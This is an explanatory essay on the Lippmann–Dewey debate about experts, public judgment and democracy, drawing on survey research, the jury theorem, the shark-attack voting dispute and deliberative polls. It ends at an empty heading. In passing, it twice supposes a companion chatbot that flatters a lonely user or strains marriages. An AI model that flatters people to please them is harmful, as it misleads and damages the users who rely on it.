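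In another passage quoted on the web page *Issues serve as occasions for public involvement in politics*, Marres observes that it can be unclear whether people could put an issue into words only because a public had already formed. When two neighbors in the village talk over a fence and find out that the children in both their families have been sick since spring, they have perhaps begun to form a public and to put the issue into words at the same time.

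## Dewey's reply on experts and ordinary judgment

Dewey had to explain how people who cannot do an expert's work could still share in deciding what to do about the results. Neighbors can learn from each other that their children are sick, for example, but they need a chemist to test the water. Dewey worked out his answer over five years, starting with two reviews in which he accepted most of Lippmann's criticisms.

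### What Dewey granted and what he thought was missing

In his 1922 review of *Public Opinion*, which Catalán translates, Dewey wrote that Lippmann's contrast between the world outside and the pictures in people's heads stated the problem of knowledge better than professional philosophers had. He compared the belief that public opinion forms by itself to Humpty Dumpty, and thought no open-minded reader of Lippmann's chapters could put it together again. He found Lippmann's remedies least convincing, though he allowed that this might only be his own leftover bias in favor of democracy.

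Dewey did not object to Lippmann's expert bureaus, but he wanted them to serve the press before they served officials. He thought Lippmann had assumed too quickly that newspapers would stay as they were. Reporters with continuing research to draw on could explain the day's events by the conditions behind them. For example, a paper that had followed the death rate in a steel mill for years could tell its readers on the first morning of a strike why the men had walked out. Dewey also doubted that officials would act intelligently on good information if voters had none. Lippmann himself had warned that a closed body of experts might bury everyone in questionnaires and documents in seven copies, and Dewey thought only constant publicity could prevent this.

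In both of his reviews of Lippmann, Dewey made a better press central to the solution. This counts against Schudson's suggestion that Dewey had no great hopes for journalism after *Thought News*, his newspaper venture of the 1890s.

In 1925 Dewey repeated much of his praise for Lippmann, but he suspected him of attacking a straw man and questioned whether belief in the omnicompetent citizen had done the harm Lippmann saw. Lippmann plainly disliked Prohibition and Tennessee's new ban on teaching evolution in public schools. Dewey replied that hatred of the liquor trade and strong religious conviction had produced these laws, and that a king or a church with the same feelings would have imposed them too. He cited the Catholic Church, which he believed had put Darwin on its list of forbidden books. In fact, it had listed a work by Darwin's grandfather Erasmus, but not *On the Origin of Species*.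 Dewey granted that democracy offers no automatic protection against the abuse of power, and asked what protection Lippmann could offer against rulers who felt as strongly as the voters did.

Dewey was surprised that Lippmann had ignored proposals to organize society by occupation. He thought bystanders could hardly judge the groups in a dispute until those groups were better organized and more open to view. He suggested something like a guild or a "soviet," the Russian word for a council, and asked readers to notice that he had not written "Bolshevik."

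Dewey's biographer Alan Ryan complains that Dewey accepted most of Lippmann's criticisms, which makes it hard for readers to see where the two disagree. Ralston, in *Deliberative Democracy as a Matter of Public Spirit*, concludes that Dewey was more a mediator between Lippmann and the Progressives, who trusted majority votes, than an opponent of Lippmann. This reading fits the friendly tone of the reviews but plays down a direct disagreement. Lippmann wanted experts to inform officials and so take a burden off the citizen, while Dewey thought informing the citizen came first.

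### The argument about experts

Dewey gave his full reply in the last two chapters of *The Public and Its Problems*. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. How well people judge depends on the knowledge, tools and habits they share with others, and not only on individual ability.
2. Experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve.
3. The people who live with a problem know that it exists and where it hurts, even if an expert knows better how to cure it.
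4. So the public should report its troubles and judge what to do about them, while experts should find out the facts and publish them.

To support the claim about shared knowledge, Dewey notes that an ordinary mechanic can talk about ohms and amperes, which Isaac Newton could not have done. If Newton were alive now, he would soon know far more than the mechanic, but Dewey thinks this supports his point, because Newton would be no cleverer than before and would only have more to think with. Dewey concludes that the general level of knowledge matters more for public judgment than differences in intelligence quotients. Lippmann, who had quarreled with Lewis Terman over intelligence tests a few years earlier, would probably have welcomed this conclusion.

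The example of the mechanic shows that ordinary people can come to understand things that once baffled geniuses. But mistakes about policy are harder to notice than mistakes in wiring a radio, which stays silent if it is wired wrongly. A voter who is wrong about a tariff may never find out, since prices rise and fall for many reasons. Shared knowledge of public affairs will therefore spread more slowly than knowledge of radios, unless somebody traces the results of policies and tells people about them. Dewey accepts this, and it is one reason he emphasizes research so strongly.

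Dewey did not think that powerful people understood the system much better than others did. He compared a successful businessman to someone who builds a sawmill beside a river and skillfully uses a current he did not make and cannot control.

In his early reply to Henry Maine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey had already argued that the position of the wise few tends to distort their view of the public interest. In 1927 he wrote that the more experts form a class of their own, the more they are "shut off from knowledge of the needs" they ought to meet. He added that the case for rule by experts defeats itself. If the masses were as ignorant, jealous and unstable as it assumes, they would hardly submit quietly to intellectuals. The experts would have to become the tools of big business or seek popular support, which would give ordinary people a share in government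 again.

Dewey doesn't name anyone who made this case for rule by experts, and Lippmann had not made it. Still, Dewey's point about lost knowledge applies to Lippmann's bureaus, because their statisticians may overlook what steelworkers know about the air in the mill.

Lippmann could answer that the bureau should send someone to talk to the steelworkers. Even a dictator can commission a survey, so the need for information does not by itself show that ordinary people should have any power. But Dewey says that people must inform experts in ways that "force the administrative specialists to take account of the needs." An official who may lose the next election has a reason to read the steelworkers' answers that a dictator's official may not have.

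Someone might also want a share in government for reasons unrelated to information. Ralston quotes the judge Learned Hand, to whom Lippmann dedicated *The Phantom Public*. Hand said he would find it "irksome to be ruled by a bevy of Platonic Guardians" even if he knew how to choose them, because he would miss having some part in public affairs. Dewey had once held a similar view, writing in his reply to Maine that people cannot rest content with a good "procured from without." This objection, unlike the argument about lost knowledge, would still stand if the guardians knew everyone's needs perfectly.

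The conclusion leaves citizens with much less to do than the omnicompetent citizen had. Dewey says they need not be able to carry out investigations, only to judge how the results bear on their common concerns. A chemist would tell the villagers with the poisoned wells what was in the water, and an engineer would price a new well and a lining for the waste pit. The villagers would then have to decide which to press for.

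Dewey thinks it is easy to exaggerate how much intelligence such judgments require. He says nobody can tell how well the public would judge until it has the facts, and that better education would improve its judgment further. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the public is stupid, but Lippmann's main complaint was that people have too little time. Judging a chemist's report takes less time than writing one, but Dewey's citizen belongs to many publics and would have many reports to judge. The best remedy Dewey can offer is to make the reports easier to take in.

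### How a majority comes to be one

Dewey agreed with the critics that majority rule by itself is foolish, but he thought it never operates by itself. He quoted Samuel Tilden, who ran for president in 1876, as saying that "the means by which a majority comes to be a majority" matter more. By this Dewey meant the debates before the vote, the changes people make to a proposal to meet a minority's objections, and the minority's knowledge that it has had a chance and may win next time.

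Suppose the town deciding whether to close its main street to cars holds a meeting before it votes. The fifteen people who would have misread the question may discover their mistake. Those who worry about ambulances getting through can ask for a gate that ambulance drivers can open. The shopkeepers and the people who want quiet will learn that they disagree about what should happen on the street once the cars are gone. The town may still close the street, but the council will know much more about what the majority wants.

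Lippmann had compared an election to a battle in which the larger side wins without fighting. Dewey accepted that ballots replace bullets, but thought it more important that people who need votes have to discuss and persuade, which people use force to avoid. He also took from Alexis de Tocqueville, who observed American democracy in the 1830s, the idea that popular government educates people. It makes them argue in public, and so they come to see that they have common interests, even if they are confused about what these are.

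This is a good reason to value discussion before a vote, but it does not show that such discussion usually happens. Lippmann had also shown that a candidate can win with a slogan that opposing groups of voters hear as different promises. Dewey says that minorities fare better in countries with popular government than in certain European states, but he gives no details. Black citizens in the American South had little reason to expect to win the next vote. Tilden's remark is more useful for telling good majorities from bad ones than for defending elections as they were.

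### What an organized public would need

Dewey thought his conditions for an organized public were necessary, but he did not claim they would be enough. He began with freedom to investigate society and publish the results, which he thought required more than the absence of censorship. Americans treated the Constitution, the Supreme Court and private property as sacred, which made it hard to study how they worked. The social sciences had also split into departments that seldom learned from one another. The government paid for research into hog diseases but had barely begun to fund research into children's mental and moral development.

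Dewey also argued that investigation has to be continuous. He compared a public that forms opinions only in a crisis to a doctor who can relieve an emergency but never treats its cause. Even if the public judges the crisis correctly, it may make the underlying trouble worse. He complained that social scientists published too late to affect decisions, while newspapers reported crimes and accidents with so little connection to anything else that only the date showed what year they happened. He wanted social research to appear in the daily news.

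Findings are useful only if they reach people. Dewey remembered a man with little schooling who said that certain matters would one day be "not only found out" but "known." A newspaper that read like a sociology journal would have few readers, so Dewey wanted writers with the skills of novelists and dramatists to present the facts. In his 1925 review, he had observed that most people buy sugar for its taste rather than its nourishment, and he hoped they would come to buy facts in the same way. However, propagandists can use the same skills without waiting for the research.

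Finally, people have to talk to one another in person. "Vision is a spectator; hearing is a participator," Dewey wrote. He thought that people were only partly informed by what they read until they had discussed it with others. A villager who reads the chemist's report learns what is in the water. By talking to his neighbors, he also learns who else is ill and who is afraid of losing a job at the mine.

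Dewey wanted people to treat policies as *working hypotheses* and revise them based on their results. If the village lines the waste pit and the children are still sick a year later, it should try something else. This gives ordinary people a continuing task, since they are the ones who can say whether the remedy has helped.

### Pains without a known cause, and harms without pain

Dewey's best-known illustration is that the man who wears a shoe "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches," even if a shoemaker is the best judge of the remedy. The analogy does not fit many public problems. A tight shoe hurts at once, in the place where it is tight, and the wearer can take it off to confirm the cause.

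People often feel a harm but mistake its cause. Dewey mentions malaria, which people could prevent by draining and oiling swamps once they understood it. Its victims knew they had a fever, but they blamed "bad air", which is what the disease's name means in Italian, instead of the mosquitoes that carried it. Their reports were still useful because an investigator could start from who was ill, where, and since when.

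People cannot report a harm they do not feel. Dewey admits that atoms, molecules and cells affect people in ways they cannot perceive, and that people live with the consequences of technology without understanding them. If the mine's waste damages the villagers' kidneys for ten years before anyone feels ill, a chemist will know about the harm before they do. In such cases experts have to identify the harm first, and the public's role begins when they publish their findings.

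Dewey's own account of habit raises a harder case for him. He says that custom shapes what people want and what they take their interests to be, and he quotes William James, the psychologist and philosopher, on how habit "holds the miner in his darkness." A miner whose father and grandfather coughed may think of a cough as part of the job rather than something to complain about. Similarly, a lonely man may be satisfied with a companion chatbot that flatters him, because he enjoys the flattery. An interviewer who asked either man where the shoe pinched would probably learn nothing.

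Dewey could reply that he never assumed people already know all their needs. He values voting partly because the consultation and discussion around it "uncover social needs and troubles." A miner, for example, may begin to think of his cough as a grievance when he meets men from another mine who do not cough. This seems right, but it means that people's first answers may be a poor guide to what they need.

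The comparison also leaves too much of the decision to the expert. A shoe has one wearer, so wearer and shoemaker want the same result. But a new well may cost the mine enough to close one of its shafts, so helping the villagers would harm some of the miners. Engineers can work out how many jobs would be lost, but not how many jobs clean water is worth. Dewey describes the experts' role better a page or so later, when he says they should discover facts and not frame policies.

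### From the neighborhood to the nation

Dewey named no institution that would bring any of this about. He thought it "somewhat futile" to discuss political machinery before the right conditions existed, and he expected those conditions to produce their own forms. He had also grown less enthusiastic about the one suggestion in his 1925 review. In the book, he granted that people who share an occupation have strong ties, but thought these would last only where they grew out of direct contact.

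A philosopher can fairly say what a public needs without designing a constitution for it, but Dewey's conditions depend on one another, which makes it hard for a public to form. A public needs honest publicity to recognize itself, and until it does, businesses with something to hide will have "an unresisted motive for tampering" with opinion. If the mining company owns the local newspaper, the villagers may need to organize to get the chemist's report printed, but they may see no reason to organize until they have read it.

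People can break this circle by starting with only some of the conditions. A doctor who notices the same illness in six families can tell them without waiting for a free press, and six angry families may be enough to get a state inspector to come. Dewey's account would have been stronger with a few such cases of small publics forming against opposition. Modern experiments in public deliberation try to create some of his conditions with invited participants and prepared evidence.

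Scholars still disagree about who had the better argument. Ralston reports that Robert Westbrook, a Dewey biographer, reluctantly concluded that Lippmann did, while Michael Eldridge and Raymond Boisvert favor Dewey. Lippmann did better on institutions, at least, because he had proposed bureaus and tests that others could criticize in detail.

Dewey also wrote that "Democracy must begin at home, and its home is the neighborly community." By his own account, though, railways, national markets and distant wars had created the problems that confused the public. A village meeting can establish that the wells are bad, but it cannot set safety standards for every mine in the country. If one mine has to pay for clean water and its competitors do not, its customers may buy coal elsewhere. Dewey answers that revived local communities would not be isolated, because they would receive knowledge and contacts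 from the wider world. That explains how the villagers could understand the coal market, but not how their conclusions would reach a legislature or what should happen when two villages disagree.

The members of some publics don't live near one another. If a companion chatbot is straining a hundred thousand marriages, the affected spouses may live on different streets, and talking to their neighbors won't bring them together. They fit Dewey's definition of a public well, but they would have to find one another through a newspaper, a support group or a court case. A close community may also make some people less willing to talk, since a wife may not want her neighbors to know about her marriage.

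These cases are evidence against Dewey's view that democracy depends on the neighborhood, but not against the value of conversation, which people can also have in a union branch or a patients' association. Dewey probably expected too much of neighborhoods because he saw how much people learned from talking there.

### Whether Dewey imposes one idea of the good life

Dewey thought democracy was more than a way to make decisions. He called it "the idea of community life itself" and thought people develop fully only by taking part in many groups. The philosopher Robert Talisse objects that this is one view of the good life among several. In *Saving Pragmatist Democratic Theory (from Itself)* (2010), he calls Deweyan democracy "comprehensive" and argues that it cannot accommodate reasonable pluralism.

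Both terms come from John Rawls, an American political philosopher. A doctrine is *comprehensive* if it covers what is valuable in life generally, as a religion does. *Reasonable pluralism* is the lasting disagreement about such matters that Rawls expected among free people who reason well and treat one another fairly. Using these ideas, the objection runs as follows:

1. Reasonable people will go on disagreeing about what makes a life good.
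2. Governments use force, so their basic institutions should rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept.
3. Deweyan democracy shapes institutions to promote personal growth through shared activity.
4. Some reasonable people reject that ideal, so a government should not build its institutions on it.

A religious community that lives apart, runs its own schools and treats everyone kindly would fall short of Dewey's standard because it keeps its members from taking a full part in other groups. If the state redesigned the schools to give every child a wide range of associations, the parents could object that it was enforcing a philosophy they had good reason to reject.

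Talisse wants to keep a pragmatist theory of democracy but base it on the work of Charles Peirce, the founder of pragmatism. He starts from Peirce's account of how people acquire knowledge together rather than from an ideal of how they should live.

Forstenzer (2017), in *Deweyan democracy, Robert Talisse, and the fact of reasonable pluralism*, calls the objection "devastating" and then tries to answer it in Rawls's own terms. The objection depends on reading Dewey as a *perfectionist*, someone who wants society to promote a particular kind of human excellence. Forstenzer argues that Dewey is not a perfectionist in Rawls's sense, because he needs only a thin account of what is good for people, which leaves them to fill in the rest.

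Dewey's ethics offers some support for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his and James Tufts's example of a pacifist whose country goes to war. The man owes loyalty to his country but believes the war is wrong. Dewey thought that no general theory could tell him which duty comes first. Dewey also wanted schools to stop training children toward a fixed end, and he criticized the followers of Lenin and Mussolini, as well as the leaders of capitalist society, for doing this.

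But Dewey is more specific about the good life than this defense allows. He writes that the happiness "full of content and peace" is found only in lasting ties with other people. A hermit who has found peace alone could reasonably disagree. So Talisse seems right about the Great Community, if Dewey means it as a goal for governments to pursue and not just a hope.

Dewey's argument about experts is less open to objection, because people can accept it without sharing his view of happiness. A hermit who drinks the same water as the village has reason to want chemists to be free to test it, newspapers to print the results, and officials to listen when he says it tastes of metal. But if the village hears only people who come to its meetings, it will not learn what he knows about his well, and he could fairly complain.

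## What studies show about citizens' knowledge and whether errors cancel

Nobody regularly surveyed representative samples of Americans when Lippmann and Dewey debated what voters could judge. Pollsters began doing so in the mid-1930s, and political scientists have since been able to test two of Lippmann's claims. His claim that citizens know little about most public questions has held up well. He also claimed that combining the views of many such people does not make them wiser, which is true under some conditions and false under others.

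### Whether people hold the opinions they report

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964), one of the most influential studies of ordinary people's opinions, used a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. It found that on a typical question only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

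Converse concluded that most of the switching was random, because answers from the first interview predicted those in the third just as well as answers from the second did. If people had been changing their minds, their latest answers should have been the best guide to their next ones. In his model, some people held firm views, and the rest gave answers with no real opinion behind them, which researchers now call *non-attitudes*. The model fit almost perfectly on one question, about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. It fit the other questions less well, and Converse supposed that a few people had really changed their minds on those.

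If thirteen people in twenty repeat their earlier answer when asked again, the number with real opinions could still be much smaller. Suppose six have firm views and the other fourteen flip a coin each time. About seven of the fourteen will give the same answer twice by luck, which brings the total to thirteen.

An explanation more charitable to citizens gives the same figure. Suppose all twenty have firm views, but the question is so vague that each gives the answer that matches their view only 77 percent of the time. Two answers from the same person will then agree about 65 percent of the time, or thirteen in twenty. This also explains why old answers predict as well as recent ones, since the underlying view never changes. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen built a model that allowed for vague questions and answer categories. When he applied it to the main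 earlier study, he attributed nearly all the inconsistency to the vagueness.

Converse had anticipated this objection. He found that people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the standard question on it. He reasoned that if a question works for people who care about the subject, the question alone can't be at fault. That seems right, but vague wording could still be part of the problem, because someone who follows housing policy can guess what a vague question about it means. Vague wording and lack of interest probably made each other's effects worse.

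Zaller and Feldman (1992) suggested instead that people hold conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever comes to mind. If a pollster asks a woman about new housing, she may think of her son's rent one year and the traffic on her street the next. Her answers may differ because she has many opinions about housing but hasn't settled on an overall view.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, tested all these explanations and found that none accounts for most of the switching. They asked people to make the same choice twice within one survey, with other questions in between, so hardly anything could have happened to change their minds. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent switched. Improving the wording of four older questions made no significant difference, and neither did giving people the same lead-in question both times. Harder questions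 did produce more switching. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender. On a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale, 53 percent changed their answer, though having seven options also gives people more ways to switch.

Jenke and King think people decide partly at random even when they know what they want. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked them to vote for four offices. The best policy is to choose A every time, yet 45 percent did not choose consistently. The results show that switching answers is weaker evidence of having no opinion than Converse thought. They do not prove that his respondents had real opinions about electric power, because many of these surveys asked about invented candidates and people gave both answers within minutes of each other.

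Converse thought that some people held real opinions on each issue, and he called them its *issue public*. Of the eight issue publics he sketched, none included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest, on housing and power, included less than a fifth. People with firm views on race might have none on foreign aid, and vice versa. Citizens therefore divide the work of following public affairs, as a critic of Lippmann might hope, but unevenly. The number of people who belonged to all eight issue publics was more than five times what chance would produce, and so was the number who belonged to none.

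Converse also estimated that eighteen out of twenty members of Congress would keep the same position over two years. He had no repeated interviews with them, so he relied on their votes. Legislators, whom Lippmann would have called insiders, have staff, a party and a public record to keep them consistent, so the contrast with ordinary citizens reflects their jobs as much as their thinking.

### What citizens can recall

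The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania regularly tests what Americans know about the Constitution. Rozansky (2026), in *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government*, reports its August 2026 survey of 1,034 adults. Sixty-five percent could name all three branches, compared with 70 percent in 2025 and 65 percent in 2024. The drop from 2025 is small enough to be chance. Asked which rights the First Amendment protects, 73 percent mentioned freedom of speech, but only 43 percent mentioned religion, 31 percent assembly, 29 percent the press and 12 percent the right to petition the government. About a quarter could not name any.

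Ten years earlier, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans' Knowledge of the Branches of Government Is Declining* found that only a quarter of respondents could name all three branches. The rise since then is surprisingly large, and changes in how the center ran its surveys may explain part of it. The earlier survey also found that only 84 percent of respondents could name Donald Trump as the Republican candidate a few weeks after the party conventions.

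These figures would not have surprised Lippmann, who expected people to have little time for such things. However, the figures measure what people can recall when asked, and someone who forgets the word "legislative" may still know that Congress has raised her taxes. Ignorance does the most harm when a decision depends on the missing fact. For example, a voter who does not know that Congress controls spending may punish the president for a budget that Congress refused to pass.

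### How errors can cancel

Many people's votes can add up to a good judgment even when most of the voters are ignorant, though Lippmann saw no reason to expect this. Suppose a thousand people vote on whether a dam is safe. A hundred of them know the answer and the other nine hundred guess. About half of the guessers will be right, so the correct answer should win by roughly 550 votes to 450. Uneven guessing would change the result only about once in two thousand such votes.

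A crowd can do well even if nobody in it knows much. The French mathematician Condorcet proved this in 1785 in what is now called the *jury theorem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* describes its setting as a choice between two options, such as guilty and innocent, by majority vote. The theorem makes two assumptions about the voters:

- **Competence.** Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. In the simplest version, all of them have the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half.
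- **Independence.** Once the true answer is fixed, one voter's mistake does not make another voter's mistake any more or less likely.

For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where *k* is the number of voters who are right and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. As *n* grows, this probability approaches certainty, even when *p* is only just above one half:

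| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

Condorcet's jury theorem implies that, if voters judge independently, a large enough electorate is nearly always right when its voters are right 51 percent of the time on average, and nearly always wrong when they are right 49 percent of the time. No survey of ordinary size could reliably detect that difference, so the theorem can't show that the public is wise.

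### What shared errors do

Independence is the harder assumption to defend. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that it usually fails even in a courtroom, because the jurors all hear the same evidence. A witness who lies convincingly may persuade all twelve of them.

Suppose everyone in a country gets the facts from one newspaper, which misleads its readers on 30 percent of questions. When the paper is accurate, each reader has a 60 percent chance of reaching the right answer. When it misleads, each has only a 30 percent chance. Overall, each reader is right 51 percent of the time, as in the table. But a majority of 10,001 readers will be right about 70 percent of the time, not 98 percent. The majority is almost always right when the paper is accurate and almost always wrong when it misleads, so adding another million readers would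 not help.

Lippmann's account of stereotypes predicts errors of this kind, since people learn their ready-made pictures of the world from the same schools, newspapers and neighbors. The senators who argued over the marines in Dalmatia had all relied on one report, so adding more senators would not have reduced the risk of error.

People who follow a leader create the same problem. Suppose voters are right 51 percent of the time when they judge for themselves, but slightly more than 2 percent of them copy one person instead. In a large enough electorate, the majority will be wrong whenever that person is. More competent voters give more protection. If they are right 60 percent of the time, about a sixth of them can copy a mistaken leader before the majority goes wrong.

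*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a fundamental tension between the theorem's two assumptions. When people read the best newspaper in town and discuss it with their neighbors, they probably become better informed, but they also become more likely to make the same mistakes. A thousand people who have all talked to each other therefore count as fewer than a thousand separate opinions. This does not mean that voters should avoid one another. Dewey wanted people to talk because he thought it would improve their judgment, and the theorem does not show that he was wrong.

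Shared errors can also cancel if they run in opposite directions. If half the town reads a paper that exaggerates the danger of the dam and half reads one that plays it down, the two groups' errors may roughly cancel. This is another reason for Lippmann's advice to insist on open debate between rival advocates. Such debate does not help when the rivals share the same picture of the situation, as both parties in the Senate did.

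### A stable public opinion and an informed one

Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, studied the public as a whole rather than individuals. They collected surveys from 1935 to the late 1980s and found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58 percent of these questions, the overall result never changed by as much as 6 percentage points, their threshold for a real change. Of the 173 questions asked often enough to reveal swings back and forth, only 18 percent showed any.

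Page and Shapiro explain how public opinion as a whole can be stable even if, as Converse found, individuals' answers are not. If one person switches from yes to no by chance while another switches from no to yes, the total does not change. Page and Shapiro do not think the totals come from random answers alone, since those would split evenly, and many of the results were lopsided.

However, a lopsided result can come from a few firm opinions and many random ones. If the six people with firm views in the earlier example all favor a policy and the other fourteen split evenly, thirteen of the twenty will say yes in a typical survey. Support will hold steady at about 65 percent from poll to poll, and the side with more real support will be ahead, but it would be a mistake to conclude that 65 percent of people want the policy.

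Page and Shapiro also argue that public opinion usually changes for good reasons. In a recession, for example, fewer people want to spend money on space exploration. They call this collective pattern "rational", though they admit that such cases are difficult to count. Someone looking back can usually find a plausible reason for a change, so this part of their argument is weaker than the figures on stability.

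They found that statements by experts and commentators in the news were associated with very large changes in opinion. They also acknowledge a problem Lippmann would have recognized, that much of the information reaching the public was misleading, especially about foreign affairs. They mention the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, where the American government reported a second attack on its ships that had not taken place. A citizen who supported retaliation was responding reasonably to what the government told her, much like Lippmann's islanders. Researchers cannot detect this sort of error by checking whether opinion is stable, because the polls will hardly move if everyone goes on believing the same false report.

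Researchers can look for shared error by estimating what people would choose if they knew more. The political scientist Larry Bartels did this for six American presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996). He compared voters with similar social backgrounds but different levels of political knowledge, and used the best informed to predict how the others would have voted with the same knowledge. An individual's chance of voting for a given candidate differed from this prediction by about 10 percentage points on average. Many of these differences canceled in the national totals, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better. These remaining errors were large enough to change the result of a close election.

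The same kind of simulation suggests that opinion on policies is distorted too. In surveys from 1988 and 1992, the public looked more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would have if everyone had been equally well informed. The better-informed respondents tended to be richer, older, white and male, and they gave opinions more often than others did, so the totals overrepresented their views.

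These simulations assume that a poorly informed factory worker who learned more would think like a well-informed one. That may be false, because people who follow politics may differ from others in ways that surveys don't record. "Fully informed" also means only as knowledgeable as the best-informed respondents, who would still fall far short of omnicompetence.

### Shark attacks and Lippmann's rule for voters

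Voters need very little information to follow Lippmann's rule of backing the "Ins" in good times and the "Outs" in bad ones, but the rule works only if they can tell bad government from bad luck.

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in the waters of two New Jersey counties. Frightened tourists stayed away, leaving three quarters of the rooms in the shore resorts empty in high season. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels compared President Woodrow Wilson's vote that November in the four counties that depended on beach tourism with his vote in the rest of the state, allowing for how each county had voted in 1912. They estimated that the sharks cost Wilson about 3 percentage points in the beach counties, and they presented this as evidence that voters punish politicians for things no politician controls.

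Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, tested the idea on all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. In their first estimate, an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. They also showed that the New Jersey result became smaller or less certain when they changed which counties they included and how they classified them.

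In their most damaging test, Fowler and Hall compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 cases where there had been no shark attack. If the method worked properly, about 5 percent of these cases should have shown a statistically significant difference. Instead, 27 percent did, and in 32 percent the difference was at least as large as in New Jersey.

Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general affect elections. They argued that the 1916 attacks mattered because they ruined local businesses and because people explicitly blamed Wilson, which is not true of most shark attacks. They also defended their choice of counties, explaining, for example, that they left out Essex County because its Democratic boss had worked against Wilson in 1912, which made that year's vote a poor baseline. In response to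 the tests without sharks, they said everyone knows that coastal counties sometimes vote differently from inland ones, and that their critics had not named anything else that might have shifted the Jersey Shore's vote in 1916.

Achen and Bartels are right that 97 shark attacks, most of which did not hurt local business, are a poor test of their argument. Their answer to the tests without shark attacks is less convincing. If coastal and inland voting often diverges for other reasons, a 3-point gap in one state is weak evidence that shark attacks affected votes, even if nobody can identify another cause. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) revisits the case and describes recent studies of such "irrelevant events" as reaching contrasting conclusions.

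Achen and Bartels also found that voters usually punished the party in power for droughts and wet spells throughout the twentieth century, though the effect varied widely. Their broader claim therefore does not depend on New Jersey. Fowler and Hall did not address the weather finding.

Even so, voters who react to a drought may not be foolish. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that events outside a politician's control can give voters new information about the politician. No president causes a drought, but farmers may learn from one whether he can organize relief. To show that voters are irrational, researchers would have to show that voters also punish presidents who respond well. Until someone does, it remains uncertain how well voters can apply even the simplest rule Lippmann gave them.

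### Questions of fact and questions of value

The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether mine waste has reached the village wells is such a question, but how many mining jobs the village should give up for clean water may not be. If moral questions have correct answers, as some philosophers think, the theorem could apply to them too, but there is no agreed way to check whether voters get them right more than half the time. A large majority for cleaning the wells is therefore good evidence of what the villagers want, but the theorem gives no further reason to think they are right to want it.

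The civics surveys and the dispute over sharks also concern facts, namely what the constitution contains and whether voters can tell what a president caused. Someone who scores low on such questions is more likely to support a policy that defeats her own aims, as Lippmann's professor might with the tariff, but her score does not show that she is wrong about what matters in life.

Bartels's simulations mix the effects of knowledge and values. Better-informed voters might have been less favorable to incumbents because they knew more about what the incumbents had done, or because they wanted different things from a president. The method cannot fully separate these explanations, so a government that replaced people's actual answers with simulated informed ones might replace some of their values along with their mistakes.

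Converse's doubts apply to both kinds of question, because people can lack a settled view about what is right as easily as about what is true. But his respondents' answers changed least on questions about jobs or about policies that plainly affected a group of people they could picture, and changed most on the abstract question about government and private business. This suggests that people are more likely to have real views on questions close to what they know and care about.

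Page and Shapiro's argument that errors cancel works best for questions of value. If random mistakes cancel out in a large survey, the total better reflects what people care about, and no outside expert could answer more accurately. Page and Shapiro ask who could judge the public's interests better than the public itself. This is a strong reply to Lippmann on how much people mind losing a job, but a weak one on a factual question, such as one about kidney damage.

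Many survey questions combine a question of fact with a question of value. The answer to "Should the company line the waste pit?" depends on what the waste does and on how much the villagers would give up to protect their health. A villager who has heard that the waste is harmless may say no, even though she would give up a great deal for clean water. If the pollster asks separately what she thinks is in the water and what she would give up to keep it clean, a chemist can correct her first answer without changing the second.

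## Experiments in organizing a public to deliberate

Dewey wrote that nobody could tell how well the public would judge until it had the facts. Political scientists now test this with *mini-publics*, groups of a few dozen or a few hundred citizens who are given evidence, time and people to argue with. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether ordinary people can become competent to judge a question they had hardly considered. But organizers create these groups, whereas Dewey expected a public to form itself.

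### How a deliberative poll works

An ordinary poll records what people say with little or no preparation. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, designed the *deliberative poll* to find out what they would say after thinking the question through. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the population and survey it before anyone has seen any material.
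2. A committee whose members disagree about the issues checks a briefing that gives the arguments for and against each proposal.
3. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, in small groups to which the organizers assign them at random. Moderators raise arguments from both sides and hide their own views.
4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
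5. The participants answer the original survey again, in private.
6. A control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and attends no discussions.

The researchers need the control group because opinions might change over the same weeks for other reasons, such as events in the news. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion often makes people more extreme, because they hear mostly arguments for their own side and want to fit in with their friends. To guard against this, participants in a deliberative poll meet people they disagree with and give their final answers in a private survey.

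Mailing everyone the briefing would be much cheaper, but in earlier polls that tested the effect of information separately, people who received only information hardly changed their opinions. This supports Dewey's view that people need to talk about what they read.

### America in One Room

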